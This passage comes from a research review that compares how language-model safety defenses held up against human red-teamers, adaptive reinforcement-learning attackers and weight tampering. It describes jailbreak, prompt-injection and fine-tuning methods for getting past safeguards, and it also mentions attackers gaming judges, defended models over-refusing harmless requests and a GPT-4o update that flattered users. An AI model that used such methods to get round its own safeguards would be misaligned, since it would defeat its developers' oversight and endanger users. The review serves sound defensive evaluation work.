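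3. A reviewer checked each apparent success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried, and a second reviewer checked the result.
4. GPT-4o judged the conversations that the reviewers had approved, and a success counted only if it agreed.

The testers could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit. They could not see the model's internal states or output probabilities, or write the beginning of its answer.

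For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks with HarmBench's default settings. They took the automated results for Cygnet from Zou's paper, which covered three of the six attacks. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Defense | People | Any of the automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
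| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0 | 0 |

The six automated attacks on circuit breakers had an average success rate of about 2%, but for 8.3% of behaviors, at least one attack succeeded. The 2019 guide to testing image defenses recommended counting a failure whenever any attack succeeds, which here quadrupled the measured rate. Human attackers succeeded six times as often as the six automated attacks combined.

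The automated results also predicted poorly which defense would hold up better against people. Cygnet had done better than circuit breakers alone in Zou's tests, but people broke Cygnet more often. Circuit breakers and LAT did about equally well against the automated attacks, but their results against people differed by 24 percentage points.

The testers used Cygnet through Gray Swan's API in late July and early August 2024, within about three weeks of its launch. On the public web page, a conversation ended when Cygnet's safeguard triggered, but the API let users continue. To match the web page, Li and colleagues counted only answers obtained before the safeguard first triggered. Counting later answers as well would have raised the success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%. They warn that their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, may have differed from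 the one in Zou's tests.

### Why the human and automated rates are not fully comparable

The human testers could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench behaviors took more than one turn, so some of the difference comes from the format rather than human skill. But two of the automated attacks used the model's gradients, which the testers could not see.

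The budgets were also measured in different units, a time limit for the people and a fixed amount of computation for the algorithms. Li and colleagues estimate that human testing cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might give different results. At least six people tested each defense, but they were not always the same people, and their skill varied.

The scoring also differed, but in a way that worked against the human testers, so it doesn't explain why they did better. For automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the answers first and a person checked those it had flagged. For human attacks, GPT-4o made the final decision and rejected between 6% and 12% of the successes that reviewers had approved.

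A more serious weakness is that the comparison has no undefended Llama-3, so the study doesn't show whether circuit breakers cut the human attackers' success rate to 51.7% from nearly 100% or from something like 60%. When surveyed, one tester thought the LAT model was only "marginally more difficult to break" than ordinary Llama-3, while another found it definitely harder than most models they had worked on.

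Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 minutes against DERTA, 13.9 against circuit breakers, 16.5 against Cygnet and 17.3 against LAT, which gives a rough idea of the effort involved. LAT failed more often than circuit breakers, but successful attacks on it took longer. A malicious user who wants one particular answer rather than 240 could spend far more than half an hour on it.

Testers also complained in the survey about how the defended models handled harmless questions. One said that the circuit-breaker model could lapse into gibberish while explaining what doctors do, apparently because the answer had mentioned disease. After one such reply, the rest of the conversation was unusable. Another said that LAT sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one. These anecdotes come from an optional survey, but they are consistent with the over-refusal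 that other researchers measured in both defenses.

In a separate experiment, the testers tried to recover biosecurity knowledge from a Llama-3 model that had been trained with RMU to unlearn it. They had no technical training in the subject, so Li and colleagues removed the 30-minute limit and let them spend 240 hours in total on 43 open-ended questions. They succeeded less often than on HarmBench, but their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. The testers therefore recovered some of the knowledge that RMU was supposed to remove just by conversing with the model, without fine-tuning it.

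### An automated attacker that learns from each defense

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve defenses. They used four types of attack: gradient searches, reinforcement learning, evolutionary searches in which a language model rewrites promising inputs, and manual attacks by human testers. For each defense, they ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work. The success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero.

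Circuit breakers were tested only against the reinforcement-learning attack, which had a 100% success rate on HarmBench. The attacker is a second language model without safety training. It writes an input, receives the defended model's answer and a score, and tries again. Over many attempts, training adjusts the attacker's weights so that it writes more inputs like those that scored well.

This attack is adaptive because it learns from the defended model's responses and because Nasr and colleagues gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. It does not need gradients from the defended model, but its score used the model's output probabilities, which many chat services do not show.

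The human attackers in Scale AI's study had failed against circuit breakers on nearly half of the behaviors, so the defense might have stopped a determined attacker some of the time. The 100% result makes that much less likely. It also suggests that GCG's 2.5% success rate in Zou's evaluation was due more to the difficulty of searching over text than to the model's robustness.

An attacker trained against an automatic judge may learn to score well without getting a harmful answer. Nasr and colleagues saw this in an experiment on another defense, where the attacker got high scores through mere repetition. Part of the score for circuit breakers came from HarmBench's own judge, but Nasr and colleagues say they checked all their attacks by hand, which should have caught such false successes.

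Nasr and colleagues give only one figure for circuit breakers and none for the same model without them. The result refutes the claim that the defense withstands unforeseen attacks, but it doesn't show how much extra work the defense caused attackers. They also warn against using their figures to rank defenses, since the benchmarks and attacks differ.

Two other defenses in the study also relied on training. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested. For MetaSecAlign, which is a further-trained version of Llama-3.3-70B, the study includes the comparison with an undefended model that is missing for circuit breakers:

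| Measure | Llama-3.3-70B | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a fixed attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success rate of an adaptive search | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries before the first success | 14 | 37 |

MetaSecAlign's training cut the success rate of the fixed attack by a factor of seven. It also made the adaptive attacker use two to three times as many queries, but 37 queries is still very few for an automated attacker.

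Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It covered only prompt injection, so it did not include circuit breakers. Participants and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of model and defense. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. However, many people tried each combination, and the search ran only once. Among the participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%.

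The study attributes the failures of all three training-based defenses to training on a fixed set of known attacks, which had not worked for image classifiers either. This explanation fits circuit breakers poorly, since they are trained on harmful text rather than attacks. It seems more likely that the attacker found inputs whose activations did not resemble those in the training data, as Bullwinkel's team had found with multi-turn conversations. This is a guess, because the experiment did not examine the model's activations.

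### Attackers who can change the weights

The third study, *TamperBench*, appeared at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026. Its attackers can download and modify a model. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Six of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, in some cases translated into French or combined with a jailbreak. Two fine-tuned it on harmless text, as an ordinary user might, and one altered the embeddings of the model's input.

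They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. For each model and each fine-tuning attack, they automatically searched 40 combinations of training settings. They then selected the most harmful result among those that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices per question.

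Without that limit, the search could produce models that complied with harmful requests but had lost much of their ability; one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The embedding attack took seven to eight times the computation of a fine-tuning attack, so the team ran it with fixed settings and no search. This may help explain why it did comparatively little damage to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though Schwinn and Geisler had used the same method to break circuit breakers on every request.

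The most successful attack on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including the released versions with circuit breakers, LAT and TAR. Undefended Llama-3-8B reached 0.88. After malicious tampering, the undefended model refused 10% of harmful requests on average, and the models with circuit breakers and LAT refused about as many.

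The result means that neither of these two defenses can protect the refusals of an open-weight model, although their developers had not claimed that either would survive fine-tuning.

TAR did better. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and it still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. When the team scored the same models with a different version of StrongREJECT, the average over the malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. When they applied TAR to three models themselves, the average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not improve on the other two.

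The TAR model was also much less capable before any attack. It scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for undefended Llama-3 and 10% for guessing. In 22% of its responses it failed to give the letter of an answer, although the prompt asked for one. Accepting answers in any form raised its score only to 24%. Since StrongREJECT gives less credit for vague or unconvincing answers, part of TAR's lower harmfulness may reflect a weaker model. TAR's higher refusal rate suggests that some of the protection was genuine.

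A smaller study found the same weakness. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tuned models on hazardous material for 500 steps and measured them every 100 steps. They multiplied safety, defined as the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model got wrong, by its average accuracy on three general tests, and took the area under the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\cdot \mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

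If the length of the attack is scaled to 1, a model with a safety of 0.6 and a capability of 0.6 throughout would score 0.36. One with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.15 would score only 0.135, so a model that is safe only because it is useless gets a low score. LAT scored 0.321, circuit breakers 0.297 and undefended Llama-3.1-8B 0.316. TAR scored lowest of the eleven models in the study, at 0.145 in the table of results and 0.161 in the text.

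TAR's average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, not that it had lost the knowledge. The small differences between the other models mean little, since Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per test and the undefended model was a newer version of Llama. The versions of circuit breakers and LAT they tested were also trained to refuse harmful requests, not to hide biosecurity knowledge.

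*TamperBench* also shows how much a defense's apparent strength depends on the attacker's budget. One experiment limited an attack to 64 steps, made only 2% of its training data harmful, and then tuned two defenses against it. One of these was Booster, which trains a model so that a single harmful training step achieves little. Under the weak attack, Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment reached at least 0.82.

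The main results are a lower bound on the damage, because the team used the same attacks on every model and designed none for a particular defense. They did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material. In preliminary tests, two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones from the same families.

### The results side by side

The first two columns give attack success rates. The third gives the highest harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, that any attack in TamperBench achieved.

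| Defense | People in a chat (Li and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning (Nasr and colleagues) | Tampering (*TamperBench*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 100% | Above 0.74 |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| LAT | 75.4% | Not tested | Above 0.74 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| StruQ | Not tested | 100% | Not tested |
| TAR | Not tested | Not tested | 0.76 |
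| None | Not tested | Not reported | 0.88 |

Only circuit breakers appear in all three studies. People who could only chat, a program that learned from the model's answers, and attackers who changed the model's weights all got harmful answers without needing a common technique, so it is unlikely that the original evaluation merely left out one unusual attack. If circuit breakers had failed against only one kind of attacker, a developer might reasonably have treated the failure as a gap to close, for example by adding multi-turn conversations to the training data.

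The evidence against the other defenses comes from fewer kinds of attacker. Two of the three studies tested LAT and one tested TAR, although retests devoted to TAR also count against it. Scale AI's comparison and all of *TamperBench*'s tests of released defenses were limited to Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. The testers were also not always independent of the defenses, since Stephen Casper helped write both *TamperBench* and the main paper on LAT for language models. Any resulting bias would probably favor LAT.

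### Thousands of steps claimed, several hundred confirmed

These results don't measure how much work it takes to undo a defense. For tampering, the usual measure is the number of fine-tuning steps, and developers and outside testers disagree widely about how many are needed. *TamperBench* cites a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, for the observation that papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside tests have supported several hundred at best. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number lower, at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best".

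Part of the gap arises because developers and outside testers measure different things. Developers usually report the longest attack that a defense survived, often with settings chosen in advance, while outside testers look for settings that break the defense and report how quickly they work. The longest attack that TAR was reported to survive fell from 5,000 steps to 500 after its developers corrected an error in their own tests.

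The amount of training in a step also varies. O'Brien and colleagues caution that earlier papers used different models, data and batch sizes (the number of examples per step), so step counts allow only a rough comparison. Their longest attack used 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps, or 30,000 tokens per step, while a step in TamperTest could cover at most about 16,000. A difference of this size could explain a twofold gap in step counts, but hardly the gap between several hundred steps and tens of thousands.

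A more direct test is to run the same attack for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Few Steps Further* with six defenses, which did not include TAR, circuit breakers or LAT. They applied each defense to four models and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and the team measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run.

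In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after the attack than before it, and its score rose by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the final scores of all six defended models were within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

In most runs, the defense delayed the attacker but did not stop them. One defense, VAA, did keep harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, an outcome some of these defenses are designed to produce.

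Zloczower and colleagues trace this to defenses that assume a limited attacker. They found that each of fifteen recent defenses guards against small changes to the model, guards against a short simulated attack, or relies on an internal property that training put in place. Nothing maintains that protection after release, and the attacker can train the model until the protection no longer works. The defender can't fix this by training for longer, because the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the finished model.

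Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make the process burdensome. A defense that takes more fine-tuning steps to undo burdens only the people who do the fine-tuning. Casper counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards, and someone who downloads one of these doesn't have to do any fine-tuning.

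## What is different when the model produces language

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG, raised the question of whether the contest between attacks and defenses for image classifiers would repeat with language models. It noted that developers almost never used the best image defenses in practice, because they needed too much computation, made classifiers less accurate and stopped only a narrow range of attacks. Andy Zou, its first author, led the work on circuit breakers a year later. The retests since then resemble those of 2014–2020, but the two problems differ in ways that affect how much we can conclude from the resemblance.

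Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the differences mostly work against researchers. The four, who include Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, think that adversarial problems have become harder to define, to solve and to evaluate, and that another decade of work may produce little progress. Taken one at a time, the differences are slightly more mixed:

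| Difference from image classifiers | Effect on defense | Effect on evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Text is discrete | Easier, while search methods remain poor | Harder |
| No limit on the allowed inputs | Harder | Harder |
| Another model judges success | Little direct effect | Harder |
| People find attacks that programs miss | Harder | Harder |
| Attackers can change open weights | Harder | Harder |
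| Nobody can recall released weights | Harder | Easier |
| Developers can leave knowledge out | Easier for some subjects | Harder |

### Searching through text

A gradient approximates the effect of a very small change, but replacing a token means jumping to another token's embedding. Suppose an embedding is a single number *e*, currently 0, and the attacker wants to lower a loss of *e*² − *e*. The gradient at 0 is −1, so the attacker should increase *e*, and moving to 0.5 lowers the loss to −0.25. But if the nearest available token is at 2, extrapolating from the gradient gives a loss of −2 there, while the true loss is +2.

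*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can make test results misleading. The researchers ran two existing text attacks on Vicuna, a chat model with safety training, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. But the attacks also failed on cases where brute-force search had already found a working input, so their low success rates don't show that the model was robust.

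The same researchers also attacked models that accept both images and text. Small changes to the image, found with ordinary gradient methods, easily made these models produce abusive language they would normally avoid. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of discrete text. But Schwinn and Geisler's retest of circuit breakers also suggests that discrete text makes attacks harder, since their attack succeeded on every request once it could set the embeddings directly.

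Discrete text therefore gives every language model some protection, even without an added defense, but only until attackers have a better way to search for attacks.

### No limit on the input

Researchers needed a limit such as *ε* on changes to an image because a large enough change can alter the correct label. A language model's forbidden answers stay forbidden whatever the user types, and Rando and colleagues point out that this leaves no natural limit on changes to the prompt.

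The limit on how much an attacker could change an image was artificial, but it let researchers test defenses in the same way. It also let some of them build certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the label. Such a proof requires a defined set of inputs. With language models, it is also unclear what counts as a successful attack. For example, a user who pastes in dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful output but learns nothing new.

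Researchers could restore a limit on attacks by studying artificial versions of the problem, such as one where an attack may add only a fixed-length prefix. Rando's group says the field has largely avoided such versions in favor of realistic attackers.

### Judges that can be wrong

A program can check whether a classifier gave the wrong label, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment, and researchers usually leave that to another language model. Early checks of how well these models judge harm were encouraging. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 88 of 100 examples, about half of which were jailbreaks.

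*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which also has Leo Schwinn as its contact author, reports a much larger audit. The team ran five attacks on four models, used the StrongREJECT judge to select answers that looked harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. By the paper's count, people considered only 1,437 (22%) of these answers harmful. Four other judges rated a set that was half harmful and half harmless, and on average did little better than chance. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often gave the same wrong verdict.

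People labeled only answers that one judge had already flagged, so these figures describe difficult cases. The audit leaves out the plain refusals that judges recognize easily, and it can't measure how often judges miss harmful answers. However, the attack success rate counts flagged answers, so wrongly flagged answers inflate it.

The inflation grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, and an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers it obtains. Against a model that never gives a harmful answer, 1,000 attempts still have a 63% chance of producing a false success. Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request, may make 10,000 attempts. In one of the audit's comparisons, it had the highest success rate of any attack before correction and the lowest after. The correction multiplies the success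 rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. This may overcorrect when an attack produces several flagged answers to one request, since only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

An attack can also learn to raise a judge's score without making the answers more harmful. The reinforcement-learning version of GCG, which did much better than the original against circuit breakers, uses a judge's score to guide its search. In the audit, people did not find the answers consistently more harmful as the tracked attacks continued optimizing. Part of the reinforcement-learning version's gain against circuit breakers may therefore be false, although the audit covered no defended models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that answers from models with circuit breakers could be even harder to judge, because the defense makes a model produce gibberish. The human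 tests by Scale AI and the attacks by Nasr and colleagues are more reliable on this point, since people checked the successes.

A defense can benefit from the same weakness. As Rando and colleagues note, a filter that resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because it blocks exactly the answers the judge would have flagged. Harmful answers the judge misses get past both.

### People and programs

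In ordinary computer security, people devise most of the best attacks with the help of software. Image classifiers were an exception. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple programs such as projected gradient descent broke defenses far more reliably than any person could, so people usually wrote the attack code and left the search to the computer. Against language models, experts working by trial and error routinely succeed where such programs fail, as they did in Scale AI's study and in the prompt-injection contest.

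This makes evaluation more expensive and also limits adversarial training. That method worked on images because developers could run a strong attack at every training step. Developers of language models can't have a skilled person attack the model at every step, so they train against whatever attacks a program can find.

Automated attacks sometimes succeed more often than manual ones. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges at Crucible, an online testing site built by the company Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled than the rest, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of automation alone. They also had to decide what to automate. The paper recommends that people develop the strategy and programs carry it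 out, which is close to how researchers attacked image defenses.

### Weights outside the developer's control

Someone attacking an open-weight language model wants to use its capabilities, so retraining it is a realistic threat. Letting an attacker retrain an image classifier would have made a robustness test pointless, because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

It also makes testing harder. Someone testing an image defense has to make sure that gradients with respect to the input lead toward adversarial examples. For tamper resistance, the same must be true of gradients with respect to the weights, which Rando and colleagues say often have a thousand times as many dimensions. The tester also has more settings to get wrong. The software error that replaced the random seeds in TAR's original tests shows how easily a mistake can make a defense look durable.

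A company that hosts its own model can correct a mistake after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outside evaluation found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A safeguard on an open-weight model therefore has to withstand every attack devised later, rather than only those that come before the next patch. Casper's group suggests releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights.

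Public weights help testers. Companies often change hosted models without announcing it, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what they tested or to repeat the result. The retests of circuit breakers and TAR could use the same models the developers had released.

### Leaving out what the attacker wants

An image classifier needs its knowledge of cats to label them, so removing that knowledge can't protect it. Most uses of a language model, however, don't require detailed knowledge of biological weapons, and an attacker can't extract knowledge that the model lacks. O'Brien's group showed that filtering material about these weapons out of the training data made a model much harder to misuse, though not if the attacker supplied the missing information.

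Casper and colleagues conclude from the experiments so far that filtering works for whole scientific or engineering fields but not for narrow scientific topics, or for tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether filtering can help with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering can also fail because models put together facts from scattered sources. Rando and colleagues point out that a model could know much of the plot of a Harry Potter novel just from reviews and encyclopedia articles.

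Defenders of a language model can try to remove knowledge from it, an option that image researchers never had. This complicates evaluation, because a tester must find out whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed.

### Is harmful output an easier target?

Zou and colleagues' argument for circuit breakers relied on another possible advantage, that the defender of a language model only has to cover "a well defined set" of harmful outputs and doesn't need to anticipate every input. An image classifier, by contrast, must give the right label for every image, including altered ones.

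However, the set of harmful outputs is not well defined. The same instructions can appear in different words, in another language or as computer code. An attacker can also split a harmful request into individually harmless questions and combine the answers. The argument is more convincing for outputs that a developer can list in advance, such as the exact text of a copyrighted book.

The model must also keep answering harmless questions, so the defense still has to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, which is a classification problem. Circuit breakers increased over-refusal, which shows that they separated the two imperfectly. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 had a similar task with images.

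Zou's other argument, that an attacker has to keep control throughout a long answer, has some merit. If a defense had an independent 1% chance of interrupting each token of a 200-token answer, the model would finish only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of its harmful answers. But an attacker who finds the right context may evade the defense for most or all of the answer, as in the multi-turn conversations that Bullwinkel's group studied.

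Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that once a chat model began a harmful reply, it usually continued without further pressure from the attacker. Circuit breakers changed this, making prefilling far less successful. The ability to interrupt an answer partway is therefore an advantage over a classifier's single decision. However, the defense was still not robust, because an adaptive attacker later succeeded on every HarmBench request.

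### Better models or weak attacks

Rando and colleagues consider several replies to their argument. One is that researchers are finally working on real security problems, which were always harder than the artificial problem of small pixel changes. This explains the difficulty but gives no reason to expect a solution. A stronger reply is that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones, which would be surprising if the field were making no progress.

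*AgentDyn* (2026), a test of prompt injection against AI agents, supports this reply. Three standard attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that the researchers adapted by hand to each scenario did only slightly better, succeeding 2.1% to 5.6% of the time. The paper concludes that attacks have developed more slowly than defenses.

Low rates like these could mean that the models are robust or that the attacks are poor. MetaSecAlign had also resisted a fixed attack before an adaptive search defeated it. Rando's group accepts that average behavior may have improved but sees almost no improvement in the worst case. It also says that weak evaluations make progress hard to measure. Better average behavior matters to a company whose users mostly try well-known tricks, but it offers less reassurance about rare misuse with severe consequences,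 where one successful attack may be enough. For research meant to advance scientific understanding, Rando's group recommends narrower problems with formal definitions, because progress on them would be measurable.

### AI systems as testers

If adaptive testing takes scarce expert labor, AI systems might be able to do some of that work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* using image defenses, where a program can verify success. They collected 51 implementations of published defenses and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent received each defense's code and had to produce altered images within the usual limit on the size of the changes. A defense counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on ordinary images.

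In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on the published defenses broke 11 of the 51. It got 31 to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, and carried out a working one-step attack on 13. It never found a way around masked gradients, the part of the job that most needs an adaptive attack. It also broke none of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a software library. The attempts cost less than $4 per defense for every model in the study.

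The version of *AutoAdvExBench* published later that year reports that a combination of agents broke 37% of the published defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Breaking a defense in the benchmark doesn't always refute the original paper, because the team may have run a simplified version of the defense or chosen poor settings. The team left jailbreak defenses for later work because research on them was much newer.

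By 2026 AI agents were improving attacks on language models too. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Code a set of existing gradient attacks and let it revise them repeatedly. The agent produced new algorithms that clearly outperformed all earlier ones, including against MetaSecAlign. If agents can keep improving the search over text, language models will lose some of the protection they get from discrete inputs. However, such an agent tries to raise a score, and if the score comes from an unreliable judge, the agent may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

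*AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive prompt injection with an attacker that adjusts to each defense without seeing inside the model. Its tests of ten defenses on five models showed that testing with fixed attacks often overstates how well a defense works. But *APEX* (2026), which presents another defense, reports that this attacker did little better than the original attacks against agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *APEX* leaves the attacker out of its main adaptive tests and cautions that a different attack strategy might succeed.

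## Which evaluation rules were adopted and which were neglected

The ten rules from the image retests were public by 2020, four years before the papers on circuit breakers (Zou and colleagues), LAT (Sheshadri and colleagues) and TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues). Researchers wrote the rules for image classifiers, so some need adapting to language models. Harmless requests replace ordinary images, and the random order of the training examples in a fine-tuning attack replaces a defense's random choices. With those changes, the rules apply to the evaluations in all three papers.

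| Rule | Circuit breakers | LAT | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Precise threat model | Partly: single messages that seek harmful text, but no statement of the attacker's knowledge or budget | Partly: names the attacks but sets no limits on the attacker | Yes: full access to the weights, fine-tuning only, limited computing power |
| 2. Attack designed for the defense | No: ten general tests | Partly: the team looked for jailbreaks by hand and found some | Partly: added attacks that had broken earlier versions |
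| 3. Code and model released | Yes | Yes, with a public chat page | Yes |
| 4. Cost to harmless use | Partly: general ability and 500 real requests, few of them borderline | Partly: general ability and harmless requests written by GPT-4 | Partly: mainly multiple-choice questions, plus harmless fine-tuning |
| 5. Stronger attackers do better | No: an attack with no size limit failed on over 80% of requests, and nobody followed this up | None in the main text | Partly: ran longer attacks, but took a flat loss curve as a success |
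| 6. Attacks of different kinds | Yes: translation, rewriting, gradients, changes to activations and others | Yes: six, with and without gradients | Partly: 26 attacks, all of them fine-tuning |
| 7. Search has finished | No check in the main results | No check in the main text | Partly: many settings, but no search for the best ones |
| 8. Randomness | No: one figure per test | Yes: three training runs, with standard errors | Only after the retest: three runs per attack |
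| 9. Any successful attack counts | No: separate figures and an average | Partly: separate figures, but the worst of three checkpoints in the fine-tuning test | No: separate figures and an average |
| 10. Attacks that broke similar defenses | Partly: the embedding attack, which earlier work had used against unlearning | Partly: brief fine-tuning, against the unlearning version only | Partly: ran the same attacks on older defenses for comparison |

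The three teams did best on openness and worst on the rules that required them to attack their own work.

### What the developers did well

All three teams released their code and trained models, which probably helped later research more than any single result in the papers. Qi and colleagues tested TAR using Tamirisa and colleagues' own code and model, so nobody could blame their different results on a poor copy of the defense. The retest also helped Tamirisa and colleagues, who corrected their evaluation because of it and thanked five members of Qi's team in their paper.

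The LAT team put its model on a web page where anyone could try to break it, and described the page as a demonstration of one technique, not a product meant to be as robust as possible. More than a year later, Nasr and colleagues recommended giving all academic researchers this kind of access, because people still find attacks that programs miss.

All three papers also measured how much their defenses degraded the model for harmless users, but each left out the kind of test that later showed the most degradation. The circuit breakers and LAT papers left out harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and the TAR paper left out tasks that require a written answer. Some of the measurements were careful. For example, when testing on real conversations, Zou and colleagues looked for garbled text as well as the usual refusal phrases, since a model with circuit breakers can fail in either way.

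Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary customer could still adapt a TAR model. They fine-tuned it on economics text, and its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%. Its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They warned that a customer whose data happened to include restricted material could end up with a poor model.

### What they neglected

Circuit breakers and LAT depend on assumptions about the activations behind harmful answers, and TAR depends on an assumption about how long fine-tuning attacks last. No team designed an attack to target the assumption behind its own defense, and later tests found exceptions to all of these assumptions.

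Zou and colleagues cautioned that they had tested an alternative method, which reads activations instead of changing them, only against attackers who did not know about it. They gave no such caution about circuit breakers, although none of their attacks on that defense took the rerouting into account. They and the LAT team describe how they tuned their defenses, but neither paper's main text describes similar tuning of the attacks.

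Applying rule 5 might have revealed a warning sign in TAR's evaluation. In one test, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on hazardous text for 1,000 steps. The loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% (e⁻⁷) for the correct next token, and it stopped falling after 200 steps. They presented this as evidence that the defense lasted far longer than the attacks used in training.

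The original Llama-3 is proof that a successful attack exists, as the solid gray picture was for image classifiers. Its weights predict the same text well, and an attacker who may change every weight could in principle reach them. When an attack makes no progress toward such weights for 800 steps, the search may be at fault, and Qi's team later showed that it was. The parallel is imperfect because TAR is claimed to resist only attackers with limited computing power, who might run out of steps before a sound search succeeded.

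Rule 9 would have changed the headline figures. None of the papers reports how many requests fell to at least one attack, but their separate results put limits on it. If *aⱼ* is the success rate of attack *j*, and all the attacks use the same requests, then

$$\max_j a_j \;\le\; \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_j a_j\Big)$$

The lower limit applies if the weaker attacks succeed only where the best one does, and the upper limit if no two attacks succeed on the same request. For the original tests, this gives:

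| Defended model | Average over attacks | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 9.6% to 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 23.3% to 97.8% |
| Llama-3 with LAT | 1.8% | 6.8% to 11.0% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defenses, because the two teams used different attacks and judges. But even the lower limits are more than twice the averages.

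Nasr and colleagues argue that adaptive testing of language-model defenses is "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning was ten years earlier. They object in particular to testing with fixed collections of old attacks and to running a general-purpose search such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. GCG's standard settings already require 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token suffix, so developers have little incentive to run it for longer.

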